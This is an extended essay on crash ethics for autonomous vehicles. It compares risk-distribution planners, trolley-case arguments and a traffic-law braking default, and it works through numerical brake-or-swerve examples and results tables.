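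The worst-harm term comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. He argued that people choosing rules for their society without knowing their own position in it would make the worst position as good as possible, a rule called maximin. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) describes how the philosopher Derek Leben applied maximin to crashes in 2017. Leben's vehicle would estimate everyone's chance of survival under each option and choose the option that self-interested people would accept if they didn't know which of those affected they would be. Geoff Keeling, another philosopher, replied with cases in which he thought this method gave the wrong answer.

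The inequality term needs an adjustment because the vehicle calculates risk only for collisions involving itself. If it could hit any of five nearby road users, it counts five possible collisions for itself but only one for each of them, so its own total risk would always look unfairly high. Geisslinger therefore compares the risks from separate possible collisions instead of the totals.

More seriously, the inequality term can make a plan score better for leaving one person worse off and nobody better off. Suppose the vehicle slightly raises the safest person's risk, by an amount d, without helping anyone else. The average rises by d/n, but the inequality term falls by 2d/n because this person's risk is now closer to everyone else's. If w₂ is more than half of w₁, the overall cost falls. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own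 sake. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their first test, which put w₂ well above that threshold.

### The pedestrian and the cyclist again

In the brake-or-swerve example, braking gives the pedestrian a risk of 0.060 and the cyclist none. Swerving gives the pedestrian a risk of 0.012 and the cyclist 0.050. The vehicle is empty, so only these two people count. Leaving responsibility aside for now, the planner's terms are as follows.

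| Term | Brake in lane | Swerve | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.030 | 0.031 | Brake |
| Inequality | 0.060 | 0.038 | Swerve |
| Worst harm, γ = 1 | 0.300 | 0.600 | Brake |
| **Sum with γ = 1** | **0.390** | **0.669** | **Brake** |
| Worst harm, γ = 10 | 0.000006 | 0.006 | Brake |
| **Sum with γ = 10** | **0.090** | **0.075** | **Swerve** |

With equal weights and γ at 1, the vehicle chooses braking by a wide margin, almost entirely because of the worst-harm term. The other two terms are small because they multiply harm by probability, while the worst-harm term uses the harm score alone. Geisslinger introduced γ to bring that term down to a similar size. But in this example, raising γ switches the vehicle from braking to swerving somewhere between 7 and 8, so the scaling factor also determines which of two people is in more danger.

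The worst-harm term also has the odd effect of favouring braking to spare the pedestrian a severe injury, even though braking makes the vehicle ten times as likely to hit them. This happens because the highest harm score, 0.60, is for the pedestrian if the vehicle swerves and still hits them, which has a probability of only 2 per cent. Giving priority to the worst possible injury therefore does not necessarily protect the person in most danger.

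The weights can be just as decisive. Geisslinger later asked 247 volunteers, mostly young men and mostly in Germany, to choose between distributions of risk. Their choices gave average weights of about 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm. With these weights and γ at 10, braking and swerving both score 0.0231.

### Whose fault it is

The calculation so far does not include how the pedestrian came to be in the road. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that when a crash is unavoidable, it matters how far each person was morally responsible for creating the danger. On this view, it is unfair to protect someone who steps out against a red light at the expense of a cyclist who has done nothing wrong.

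The responsibility term builds this into the planner. For each road user, the software calculates the area they could legally reach in the next few moments. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the planner treats that person as responsible for it and gives their risk less weight. Drivers also get a small value of r however well they behave, because heavy vehicles create most of the danger in traffic. Geisslinger leaves the exact values open.

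In the example with γ at 10 and equal weights, the vehicle swerves if neither person is responsible. If the pedestrian crossed illegally and has an r of 0.7, braking scores 0.069 and swerving 0.071, so the vehicle brakes and leaves the pedestrian with the higher risk. The vehicle switches from swerving to braking at an r of about 0.62.

Dividing the responsibility term by n, the number of people, is essential. The preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues divides only the average-risk term. With two people, each person's risk has a weight of 0.5 in the average. Subtracting an undivided r of 0.7 would leave the pedestrian with a weight of −0.2, which would reward the vehicle for endangering them. In a scene with ten people, any r above 0.1 would have this effect. Geisslinger recognises the danger of punishing people in this way, and the thesis adds the division, which keeps the combined weight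 above zero.

The preprint's main formula also has a misprint: it subtracts the average-risk term instead of the responsibility term, which would cancel average risk. Geisslinger and colleagues use the right term in the version they posted in July 2022, but still omit the division.

One argument for the responsibility term is that it discourages people from stepping in front of autonomous vehicles in the knowledge that they will stop. Geisslinger admits that the term could look like punishment and prefers to describe it as sharing the duty to avoid a collision. It seems a weak deterrent, since few pedestrians will know the formula. Kauppinen's argument is better: the innocent cyclist has a stronger claim to protection.

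However, a vehicle can detect that someone broke a rule much more easily than it can tell why. Geisslinger and colleagues accept Kauppinen's point that moral responsibility can be endlessly complicated, and give the example of a pedestrian who runs into the road because someone is chasing them. A car that swerves illegally might be avoiding something that only its driver can see. The planner also excludes age, so a five-year-old who ran after a ball would get the same r as an adult who did.

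### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. Some scenarios reproduce recorded traffic from several countries, and others are deliberately dangerous. The researchers compared the planner with a selfish version that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and a standard version with no risk term. They weighted the ethical terms equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated traffic follows fixed paths and never reacts to the vehicle, so they could not sensibly assign blame.

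The researchers compared the planners on the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The vehicle faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks under the ethical planner. The standard planner produced the highest risks for every group. However, in the collisions that occurred in the simulation, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to people outside the vehicle. The researchers attributed this mismatch to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of collisions.

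Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights and ran each term on its own. The figures below are total harm scores from all the collisions. Vulnerable road users are also counted as third parties.

| Planner | Vehicle | Third parties | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
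| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The combined planner caused less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish one, but slightly more to its own vehicle. It also caused more harm to people in other vehicles. Subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users from the harm to all third parties leaves 4.23 for the combined planner and 3.16 for the selfish one. A similar shift of harm from vulnerable road users to people in other vehicles may explain why total harm to third parties changed so little in the first test.

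The most important comparison for this view is between the combined planner and the one that minimised only average risk. The combined planner did slightly more harm, both overall and to third parties. It did less harm to vulnerable road users, but the difference was only 0.08, less than the harm from a single serious collision. Nearly all the improvement over the selfish planner came from counting other people's risk at all, which a planner that minimises expected harm already does.

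Equality on its own protected vulnerable road users, cutting their harm from 1.58 to 0.89. But harm to third parties as a whole fell by only 0.08, while harm to the vehicle's own occupants rose by 5.42. This looks a lot like levelling down. Part of the harm to occupants comes from hitting walls and road edges, which the other traffic can't do because its paths are fixed. The worst-harm planner, which is meant to put the worst-off first, did more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner.

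The cap had a larger effect. Adding a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 and barely changed how the harm was divided. A stricter cap of one in a million raised the total to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects the total rose because slowing down or stopping is dangerous in a simulation where the car behind never brakes.

### A planner that learns

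*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses most of the same formulas to train driving software. It keeps the Munich harm score and the terms for average risk, inequality and worst harm, but leaves out responsibility. The software was rewarded for making progress, keeping to a suitable speed and driving smoothly, while staying within a limit on the ethical penalties it could accumulate.

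The ethical cost is almost zero in most traffic, so the software at first had little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore made it revisit the rare, risky moments more often. They trained it on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic and tested it on 75 others.

Software trained without an ethical cost created an average risk of 0.398 for other road users and 0.082 for its own vehicle. With the strictest limit, the ethical version reduced these to 0.071 and 0.029. A selfish version, which counted only the vehicle's own risk, produced average risks of 0.099 and 0.041. The ethical version was safer than both alternatives for other road users and for its own vehicle. Behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with the oncoming lane full of traffic, the ethical version waited, while the version without an ethical cost tried to squeeze past.

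Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others can also protect the vehicle, because a cautious vehicle gets into fewer conflicts, but their evidence has several weaknesses. The spread in risk between scenarios was about as large as the averages. Under the loosest of the three limits, the selfish version of the software put its own vehicle at less risk than the ethical version did (0.025 against 0.031). Without the part of the software that remembers recent events, the ethical version put others at more risk than the selfish one at all three limits. The software also learned in training from pedestrians' and cyclists' true future paths with some random error added, information no real vehicle has.

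Like the Munich test, the experiment shows that a vehicle should count other people's risk. It included no version trained on average risk alone, so it cannot show whether considering equality and worst harm improves on using expected harm alone.

### Risk from the other side

Risk can also look different from another road user's position. An autonomous vehicle overtaking a car may have a clear view of the car and a safe plan for pulling in, but the car's driver doesn't know this because the vehicle is in their blind spot. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the Munich planner doesn't account for this because it estimates risk only from the autonomous vehicle's point of view.

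The planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a driver very different scores for the same collision, so critics are mistaken when they say that it ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt. But the planner does not account for how uncertain other people are about what the vehicle will do next.

Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner estimates two risks for each possible collision. The first combines the vehicle's uncertainty about the other road user with the harm to the vehicle. The second combines the other road user's uncertainty about the vehicle with the harm to that road user. An egoistic setting minimises the first risk, an altruistic setting the second, and a collective setting their average.

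The tests covered 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions and the rest involving merging or motorway traffic. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting had the worst overall result, putting the vehicle in much more danger without consistently protecting others better than the collective setting did.

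The vehicle's behaviour also changed with how predictable it was to others. At one merging point, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily anticipate its movements, but slowed down and joined behind them when they were less certain. The Munich formulas leave out this form of consideration, which made the vehicle more assertive as well as more cautious.

These percentages measure estimated risk rather than injuries, and the other traffic again did not react. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because there are hardly any good models yet of what people expect from an autonomous vehicle.

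The collective setting adds up both sides' risks and minimises the total, with no term for equality or for the worst-off. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm could adopt it without conceding anything about fairness, and could cite the altruistic setting's poor result as support.

### Whether the principles belong together

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the Munich planner's choice of principles soon after it appeared, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that some of the principles were taken out of context and that the principles could directly conflict in certain scenarios.

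An obvious objection to the planner's use of maximin is that Rawls designed the rule for a different problem. He proposed it for a society's basic institutions, which shape people's prospects over a whole life, while the planner applies it to injuries in the next two seconds. Rawls also argued that people should focus on the worst outcome partly because, in his thought experiment, they cannot know how likely each position is. An autonomous vehicle has already calculated how likely each harm is, but the worst-harm term does not use those probabilities.

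The brake-or-swerve example confirms the second complaint, since equality favours swerving and the other two terms favour braking. Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides of a similar argument in medical ethics. A well-known textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gives doctors several principles to balance, including respect for patients' choices and avoiding harm. Critics such as Bernard Gert and Danner Clouser replied that a list drawn from different moral theories offers no way to decide when the principles conflict.

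Geisslinger's thesis provides material for a reply. If each principle gives absurd answers on its own, a planner needs several and must accept some conflict between them. The thesis also contrasts philosophers, who look for complete and consistent theories, with engineers, who try to improve on what exists. The combination of principles fitted people's judgements fairly well. For 80.6 per cent of the survey's participants, some set of weights on the three principles could reproduce all nine of their answers, whereas random answers would fit only about 7 per cent of the time.

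This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the principles conflict. Most people balance several moral considerations, and few would give up all but one to avoid conflict. But the survey could hardly reveal a missing principle, because every question described two anonymous people only by a probability and a harm score. The reply also leaves the choice of weights open. Participants' weights varied widely, and Geisslinger concedes that averaging them produces a compromise rather than a consensus. In close cases such as the pedestrian and the cyclist, the outcome depends on the weights and the exponent, which the principles don't specify.

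Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book on dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that they argue in it that the public has to decide whom the vehicles should save. This question is very close to the trolley question that risk distribution was meant to replace.

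## The case that trolley cases still matter

The planners described so far use estimates of how likely the vehicle is to hit each person and how badly it would hurt them, and one design also uses whether the person broke a rule. Defenders of trolley cases argue that it also matters how a person comes to be harmed, and that simplified cases are a good way to find out why.

Geoff Keeling, the philosopher who criticised Leben's maximin vehicle, defends the relevance of trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). He answers the objections that trolley cases will never happen, that a learning system could not use the answers, and that the question is political rather than moral. He responds to the objection about risk by arguing that nobody can weigh outcomes by their probability before deciding which are worse.

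### Changing one thing at a time

A philosopher can stipulate the facts of a case, and so can change one factor and keep everything else the same, as in a controlled experiment. Foot's tram driver can steer towards one man instead of five, and a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. In both cases one person dies and five live, the outcome is certain and nobody is to blame for the danger. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one man but the surgeon may not kill the patient, so something other than the number of deaths must explain the difference.

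Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, likewise argues that trolley cases are more like laboratory experiments than like building models. Millar's tunnel problem is a poor experiment by this standard, because a single case can show what people think but not which of its features makes them think it.

Two trolley cases usually differ in more than one way. Pushing the man off the footbridge involves touching him, uses his body to stop the trolley and endangers someone who was safe. A philosopher who suspects that the touching makes the moral difference can test this by imagining him on a trapdoor that opens with a lever. A deeper weakness is that the result of a thought experiment is a moral judgement, which may be mistaken.

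### "Not going to happen"

The most common objection is that autonomous vehicles will never face a trolley case. Defenders usually reply with a plausible example, such as a bus that swerves into the vehicle's lane on a narrow bridge. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argues that such examples rest on assumptions that are hard to reconcile. As Keeling explains it, a vehicle going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and one going too fast to avoid the dilemma probably lacks the control to choose.

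Keeling grants this for the sake of argument but still rejects the conclusion, because he thinks a case can be relevant even if it never happens. The ideal gas law describes many real gases well, even though it assumes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy, and no real gas consists of such particles.

Keeling applies this to the researchers Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. He replies that if harm were all that mattered, the surgeon would be obliged to kill the patient. This is a little unfair to them, since a main goal need not be the only one. But it's a good argument against anyone who thinks a vehicle should consider only expected harm, and it works even if no vehicle ever meets a trolley case.

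The philosopher Fiona Woollard finds this reply convincing, but in *The New Trolley Problem* she doubts that moral distinctions carry over unchanged from people to cars. The comparison with gases hides this difficulty, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, and nobody can do that for a moral principle.

In Keeling's car example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An autonomous vehicle can either brake, letting the motorcyclist slide into the crowd and kill them, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks requiring the vehicle to accelerate would be too demanding, so it seems to matter whether a vehicle kills people or only lets them die.

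Woollard replies that a requirement to intervene can be too demanding for a person, whose body and life are their own, but not for an empty car. Its programmers have to give it some response anyway, so requiring it to intervene puts no extra burden on them. A government could make minimising traffic deaths a condition of allowing these vehicles on the road. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible. Her argument therefore removes one reason for the vehicle not to intervene, but the motorcyclist may still have a right not to be killed.

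The Munich planner would probably brake here, but for a reason unrelated to this debate. It counts only collisions that its own vehicle might have, so it ignores the danger to the crowd. A simulation that penalised every injury in the scene would instead push the vehicle towards ramming the motorcyclist. Designers therefore take a position on killing and letting die when they decide which collisions to count.

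### Answers that a learning system cannot use

Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases suit only software that follows explicit rules, while developers increasingly use neural networks that learn from examples. Keeling calls this the Impossible Deliberation Argument and concedes that it is decisive against one use of trolley cases. Some philosophers, including Leben, have proposed collision algorithms that take a description of a crash and return the actions the vehicle may choose. These algorithms need explicit rules. They also need the number of people in danger and each person's chance of survival, information a real vehicle may not have.

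Keeling defends a different use of trolley cases. He distinguishes a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing an action, from a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an action right, and he wants trolley cases to help only with the criterion. A utilitarian, for example, can believe that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare and still advise people to be grateful and kind instead of calculating, if that produces more welfare. Engineers, philosophers and others with a stake in the vehicles would use the criterion to judge technical decisions during development, a practice known as value-sensitive design.

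This reply succeeds, and it brings Keeling close to Basl and Behrends. According to Woollard, they also think trolley cases can identify considerations that programmers should take seriously when choosing how to train a vehicle. Keeling shows that the cases could help engineers, but he gives no example of a design decision that a trolley case changed.

He may also have conceded too much. The Munich planner uses an explicit formula, and Waymo checks its learned model's trajectories against fixed limits. Developers could give either system a rule suggested by trolley cases, such as a ban on steering onto an occupied pavement.

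### A moral answer to a political question

Himmelreich's political objection is that one person makes the moral judgement in a trolley case, when a whole society has to choose. People disagree about moral principles, so many will reject any answer based on a single principle, and they need a compromise instead.

Keeling agrees that a good answer must be broadly acceptable, but denies that this rules out moral argument. Laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments, and most people accept them. He adds that acceptance isn't enough. In social choice theory, as the economist Kenneth Arrow developed it, a procedure turns individual preferences into a collective decision based only on those preferences. But if a society preferred an immoral rule for its vehicles, there would still be a moral reason to reject it.

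Keeling's reply only partly works. He is right that popularity doesn't make a rule just, but people accept laws against murder because they already agree about murder, and they don't agree about crashes. Nyholm also points out that Himmelreich uses "social choice" more loosely than Arrow did, to mean something like Rawls's later political philosophy, in which people with different moral views look for terms they can all support. Keeling's criticism of adding up preferences therefore doesn't apply to Himmelreich's argument.

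Trolley cases can supply arguments in that kind of discussion without settling it. For example, Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes that the trolley problem influenced the German ethics commission report that led to the country's 2021 law on autonomous driving.

### Killing, letting die and using someone

Nyholm notes that Foot and Thomson used trolley cases to illustrate distinctions that a count of deaths leaves out. That purpose is nearly the opposite of reducing ethics to numbers, which some critics complain the cases do.

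One of these is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. Foot's tram driver foresees the death of the man on the narrow track but does not need it. If the man found a foothold and survived, the driver's plan would still have worked. The judge's plan fails unless the innocent man dies, because his death is what satisfies the rioters.

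Foot came to think that this difference played only a minor part in such judgements. She relied instead on the contrast between negative duties (not to harm) and positive duties (to help). Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, illustrate it with two of her hospital cases. In one, a patient needs a dose of a drug large enough to save five others. The doctor may give it to the five, since only duties to help are in conflict. In the other, the organ case, saving the five would break the stronger duty not to harm.

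Foot's distinction between killing and failing to help has difficulty with Thomson's bystander. Throwing the switch kills one person, while doing nothing only fails to help five, so the distinction seems to forbid throwing it. Yet most people think it permissible. Philosophers have tried many other explanations, and Keeling thinks Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm fits people's intuitions better than most. He suggests that engineers could consider it. Roughly, the principle may allow a death caused by the very event that saves the larger number, but not one caused by a mere means to saving them. Turning the trolley away from the five both saves them and kills the one, whereas pushing the man off the footbridge is only a means of stopping the trolley.

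In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson withdrew her earlier judgement that a bystander may turn the trolley away from five people and onto one workman. She imagined a bystander who could also turn it onto himself. Morality doesn't require him to die for the five, she argued, but if he is unwilling to, he may not make the workman die for them instead. She concluded that a bystander who can't turn the trolley onto himself may not turn it onto the workman either.

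This retraction is awkward for anyone who treats judgements about trolley cases as experimental results. Hölzer also draws a practical conclusion from it. Paulo and Kirchmair admit that no explanation of the standard judgements has convinced many philosophers, and Hölzer suggests that one response is to give up the idea that a vehicle may redirect danger at all. But Thomson changed her mind about the bystander, not about Foot's driver, who will kill five people if he doesn't turn the tram. A vehicle that is itself about to hit five people seems closer to the driver's case than to the bystander's.

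The distinction between harming and failing to help matters more clearly in a case of Woollard's that resembles Kamm's ambulance. A driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital along a road too narrow to swerve on, and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. If the car stops, the delay will kill the passenger, and if it carries on, it will crush the pedestrian. One person dies either way, but Woollard thinks any plausible ethics for driverless cars must require the car to stop. If there were two dying passengers, minimising deaths would mean running the pedestrian over.

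### The microcar

In *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Paulo argues that direct analogies with the bystander and footbridge cases can guide judgements about some crashes. Hölzer describes a car version of the footbridge case from Paulo and Kirchmair's 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. An empty autonomous car's brakes fail as it approaches a red light, and it is about to hit five pedestrians. The only way to save them is to steer a small autonomous vehicle, with one passenger inside, into the car's path.

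In the invented figures below, the pedestrians keep some risk in the second row because the microcar might not stop the runaway car completely.

| Plan | Risk to each pedestrian | Risk to the passenger | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the microcar alone | 0.70 | 0 | 3.50 |
| Steer it into the car's path | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

A system that controlled both vehicles and minimised expected harm would sacrifice the passenger. Paulo and Kirchmair think this is wrong, although they would allow a car to swerve away from a larger group towards a smaller one.

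The principle of distributing risk fairly doesn't explain what is wrong with the plan. With the Munich formulas applied to all six people, steering the microcar would reduce the average risk from 0.58 to 0.20 and the inequality term from 0.23 to 0.20. The worst possible injury would be about the same under both plans, and nobody has broken a rule.

Double effect seems to explain it better, since the plan uses the microcar to save other people. But the comparison with the footbridge isn't exact. On the footbridge, the man's own weight stops the trolley, whereas the microcar would stop the runaway car just as well with nobody inside. So the passenger's death is arguably a side effect, like the death of the man on Foot's narrow track.

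Woollard discusses a similar case, in which a car with passengers can prevent a crash by putting itself in the way. She compares it to a footbridge case in which the bystander is inside a heavy metal sphere whose weight stops the trolley. The passengers don't have to do anything, so they can't complain that the rescue demands too much of them, but they can object to being put at risk inside something that others are using for a rescue. Woollard thinks the protection against being used this way combines the distinction between doing and allowing with elements of double effect. She also thinks people may have to negotiate new moral distinctions for cars instead of discovering how the old ones apply.

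Paulo and Kirchmair admit that the microcar case is somewhat far-fetched. It depends on vehicles sharing a lot of information, and Hölzer thinks the book significantly overestimates how much information connected cars will have. A microcar running the Munich planner alone would not sacrifice its passenger, because it would not count a collision between another car and the pedestrians. The case is therefore mainly a warning about systems that coordinate several vehicles and simulations that add up everyone's injuries.

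### People already in danger and bystanders

Hübner and White consider a more ordinary manoeuvre, steering onto the pavement to avoid a worse crash on the road. They respond to Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who in 2017 defended harm minimisation on grounds of self-interest. Gogoll and Müller argued that if owners could choose their cars' settings, even considerate people would eventually choose to protect themselves, and everyone would end up less safe. They therefore wanted one compulsory setting that minimises harm. Since nobody knows whether they will be a passenger or a pedestrian in a future crash, this setting would give each person the best chance of escaping harm.

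Hübner and White reply that the same reasoning would justify the survival lottery, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. In a society with perfect transplant surgery, a computer picks a healthy person at random whenever their organs could save at least two patients, and doctors kill that person. The lottery improves everyone's chance of survival, but killing someone this way still seems unacceptable. Hübner and White conclude that a vehicle should not draw uninvolved people into a crash, even to reduce deaths, but should still minimise harm among those already involved.

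They offer two ways to decide who is uninvolved. One follows Foot's duties and counts people as uninvolved if inaction by the vehicle would leave them unaffected. The other comes from a 1976 article by Thomson about the claims people have against each other. In her example, a mayor has invited someone to picnic on a side track and promised that it is safe, while five workmen on the main track have accepted extra pay for the danger. She thinks the mayor should not turn a trolley towards the picnicker, even to save the five. By this standard, people are uninvolved if they can reasonably expect to be safe where they are and have not accepted the risks of traffic.

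Hübner and White don't choose between these definitions, but the choice would matter in the brake-or-swerve example. The cyclist in the next lane is safe unless the vehicle swerves, so Foot's approach would forbid swerving. On Thomson's approach, the cyclist counts as involved because they have entered traffic, so the vehicle could swerve if that did less expected harm. A customer at a roadside café would be uninvolved under either definition.

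Foot's approach is hard to apply to a planner that chooses a new trajectory every tenth of a second, because "no action" could mean holding its speed or braking in its lane. Hübner and White acknowledge another difficulty. Foot's driver harms someone whichever way he steers, so a vehicle may have the same duty to avoid harming each person it could hit. They answer that a programmer is arguably more like a bystander than a driver. This answer is not very persuasive, since the programmer helped create the vehicle that is now a danger.

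Thomson's approach avoids both problems, and developers could mark pavements and cafés as off limits on the vehicle's map. Hübner and White add that such fixed limits would make a vehicle easier for other drivers to predict. However, even normal driving puts café customers at a tiny risk, so designers would still have to decide how much risk to allow.

### Kamm's doubts

Kamm has developed trolley cases for decades, but she is wary of applying them to cars. Nyholm reports two reasons she gave in a 2020 chapter. First, the people at risk in the classic cases are equally innocent, but on the road, she argues much as Kauppinen does, whoever caused the danger may be more liable to bear the harm. Second, she and Thomson wanted to know when a bystander may save some innocent people by killing others, and many car cases don't test this, such as a picture of a car that must hit either three grandfathers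 or four toddlers.

Kamm (2024) extends the problem beyond trolleys. In a Tanner Lecture, she asks whether it is permissible to redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a small town. She also asks whether it is permissible to turn a trolley off its track and onto a slope, towards someone who is nowhere near any track. The slope case is close to the café example, and she presents it as a question to investigate.

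Her doubts are a good reason not to apply a verdict about a trolley case directly to a car. They are a weaker objection to the experimental method, which can include fault as another factor. A philosopher could describe the same crash twice, with the pedestrian crossing legally in one version and against a red light in the other, and see whether the judgement changes.

The philosopher Allen Wood has a more basic complaint, which Nyholm also reports. Wood admired how the novelist Dorothy Allison responded to a dilemma about whom to rescue with a single lifeboat. She refused to answer and asked why there weren't more lifeboats. Her question is often the better one for vehicles, since driving more slowly past a school can prevent a dilemma. But it doesn't settle what a vehicle should do once its brakes have failed.

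### Leaving out probabilities and bringing them back

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, criticises Paulo and Kirchmair for changing their approach to probability. They defend trolley cases by arguing that realistic detail can obscure the moral issue, which for them doesn't include the chance that an object in the road is a person or that a crash would be fatal. But later in the book, when they advise governments on regulation, they insist that rules for vehicles take probabilities into account.

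This is not in itself a contradiction, since an engineer can test a beam indoors and still allow for wind when designing a bridge. But the engineer knows how to calculate the effect of wind, and Hölzer finds no comparable method in the book. The book leaves open how much probabilities matter morally when a vehicle has to act before the outcome is certain, and how to compare injuries of different severity.

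Suppose that, in the microcar case, steering into the runaway car's path gave the passenger only a 1 per cent chance of a broken arm. Many people who object to the original plan would probably accept this one, and some would think it wrong to let the five pedestrians die. Somewhere between that small risk and near-certain death, the passenger's objection becomes strong enough to rule the plan out. A designer who wants to program the constraint has to put a number on that point, but can't find it using a case in which every outcome is certain.

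## The case for following traffic law and braking

Human drivers almost never work out how much risk to one stranger would be acceptable to save five others. They learn the traffic rules, keep their distance and brake when something goes wrong. On this view, an autonomous vehicle should likewise meet its legal duties to everyone on the road, drive so that it can stop in time, and brake in its lane when a crash threatens. It would then not need to add up expected harms or resolve trolley cases.

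In Millar's tunnel problem, such a vehicle would approach slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road it could see. If the child ran out too close for it to stop in time, it would brake as hard as possible and stay in its lane. The child might still die, but supporters of this view would describe the death as a crash the vehicle failed to prevent rather than a decision to kill the child.

### Braking as the default

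Hölzer argues that a vehicle should swerve only if it can reliably estimate how much danger the swerve would add, and he doubts that it can. Other road users may react unpredictably, and the sensors may have missed some of them. Leaving the road is worse, because the surface may be loose and the vehicle could roll over or hit an obstacle. Until engineers can manage these uncertainties, he wants braking to be the default response to a threatened crash.

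Simple physics supports braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second, about 47 kilometres per hour, when a pedestrian steps out 9 metres ahead. If the car immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it hits the pedestrian at 5 metres per second, with about a seventh of its original kinetic energy. Braking makes the impact milder for whoever is in front of the car, even if the software has misidentified them. A swerve helps only if the software is right about what is in the other lane. Braking has uncertain effects too, since the driver behind may react late, but it gives the software fewer things to get wrong.

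Hölzer also thinks braking fits the rules that Paulo and Kirchmair propose for regulators, which include reducing risk, obeying traffic law and interfering as little as possible. This is less convincing, because their rules also include saving the greatest number, and a car may kill more people by braking towards five than by swerving towards one. He replies that a trolley-like dilemma would most likely begin with someone breaking the law, and that it seems wrong to weigh law-abiding people's lives against the lives of those who caused the danger. Sparing the law-abiding has some public support in surveys. But a brake failure or a fallen tree can also create a dilemma in which nobody in danger has done anything wrong.

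Hölzer discloses his job at Mercedes-Benz, but he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate at Hamburg University of Technology and says the views are his own. A manufacturer would still benefit from a braking default because it is easier to test and probably easier to defend in court than software that chooses between people.

Hölzer's argument also resembles the expected-harm view. He recommends braking because it will probably do less harm, given how little the vehicle knows. A developer who compared driving policies in simulation might choose a braking policy for the same reason, and might drop it once predictions became good enough. Hölzer allows for that change when he writes "until". Someone who thinks the vehicle should never swerve into a cyclist, however good its predictions, needs a different argument.

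### Three conditions for swerving

Hölzer points to an existing rule that treats braking as the standard response. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along its lane while a human driver stays ready to take over. According to the United Nations (2020) treaty record, the regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour, and the current one allows up to 130.

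The regulation treats a collision as imminent if the vehicle can't avoid it by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. A collision with a stationary obstacle is therefore imminent within about 17 metres at 47 kilometres per hour, and within about 130 metres at 130 kilometres per hour.

The vehicle may then take evasive action only if it meets three conditions, which Hölzer summarises. The table applies them to the brake-or-swerve example, first with the cyclist in the next lane and then with that lane empty.

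| Condition | Cyclist in the next lane | Next lane empty |
|---|---|---|
| Swerving is at least as safe for occupants and other road users as braking | Narrowly fails: expected harm of 0.062 against 0.060 | Met: 0.012 against 0.060 |
| Swerving does not cause a collision with anyone in the vehicle's predicted path | Fails if a 10 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist is too high | Met if a 2 per cent chance of still hitting the pedestrian is low enough |
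| Swerving does not force another vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably | Depends on how close the cyclist is | Met |

With the cyclist there, the vehicle should brake. But the safety comparison is as sensitive to small changes in the estimates as it was for a planner that minimises expected harm. Even if swerving were safer overall, it would make the cyclist less safe, so the result also depends on whether "at least as safe" applies to everyone together or to each person separately.

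The main difference between this rule and minimising expected harm is the ban on causing another collision. If braking would almost certainly kill the pedestrian, a planner that added up risks would swerve despite a 10 per cent chance of injuring the cyclist. The regulation would forbid that swerve if a 10 per cent chance counted as causing a collision, but Hölzer's account of the condition gives no percentage. A planner that makes predictions with bell-shaped probability distributions never calculates a probability of exactly zero, so a complete ban on risk would forbid every swerve. The manufacturer therefore has to choose a threshold.

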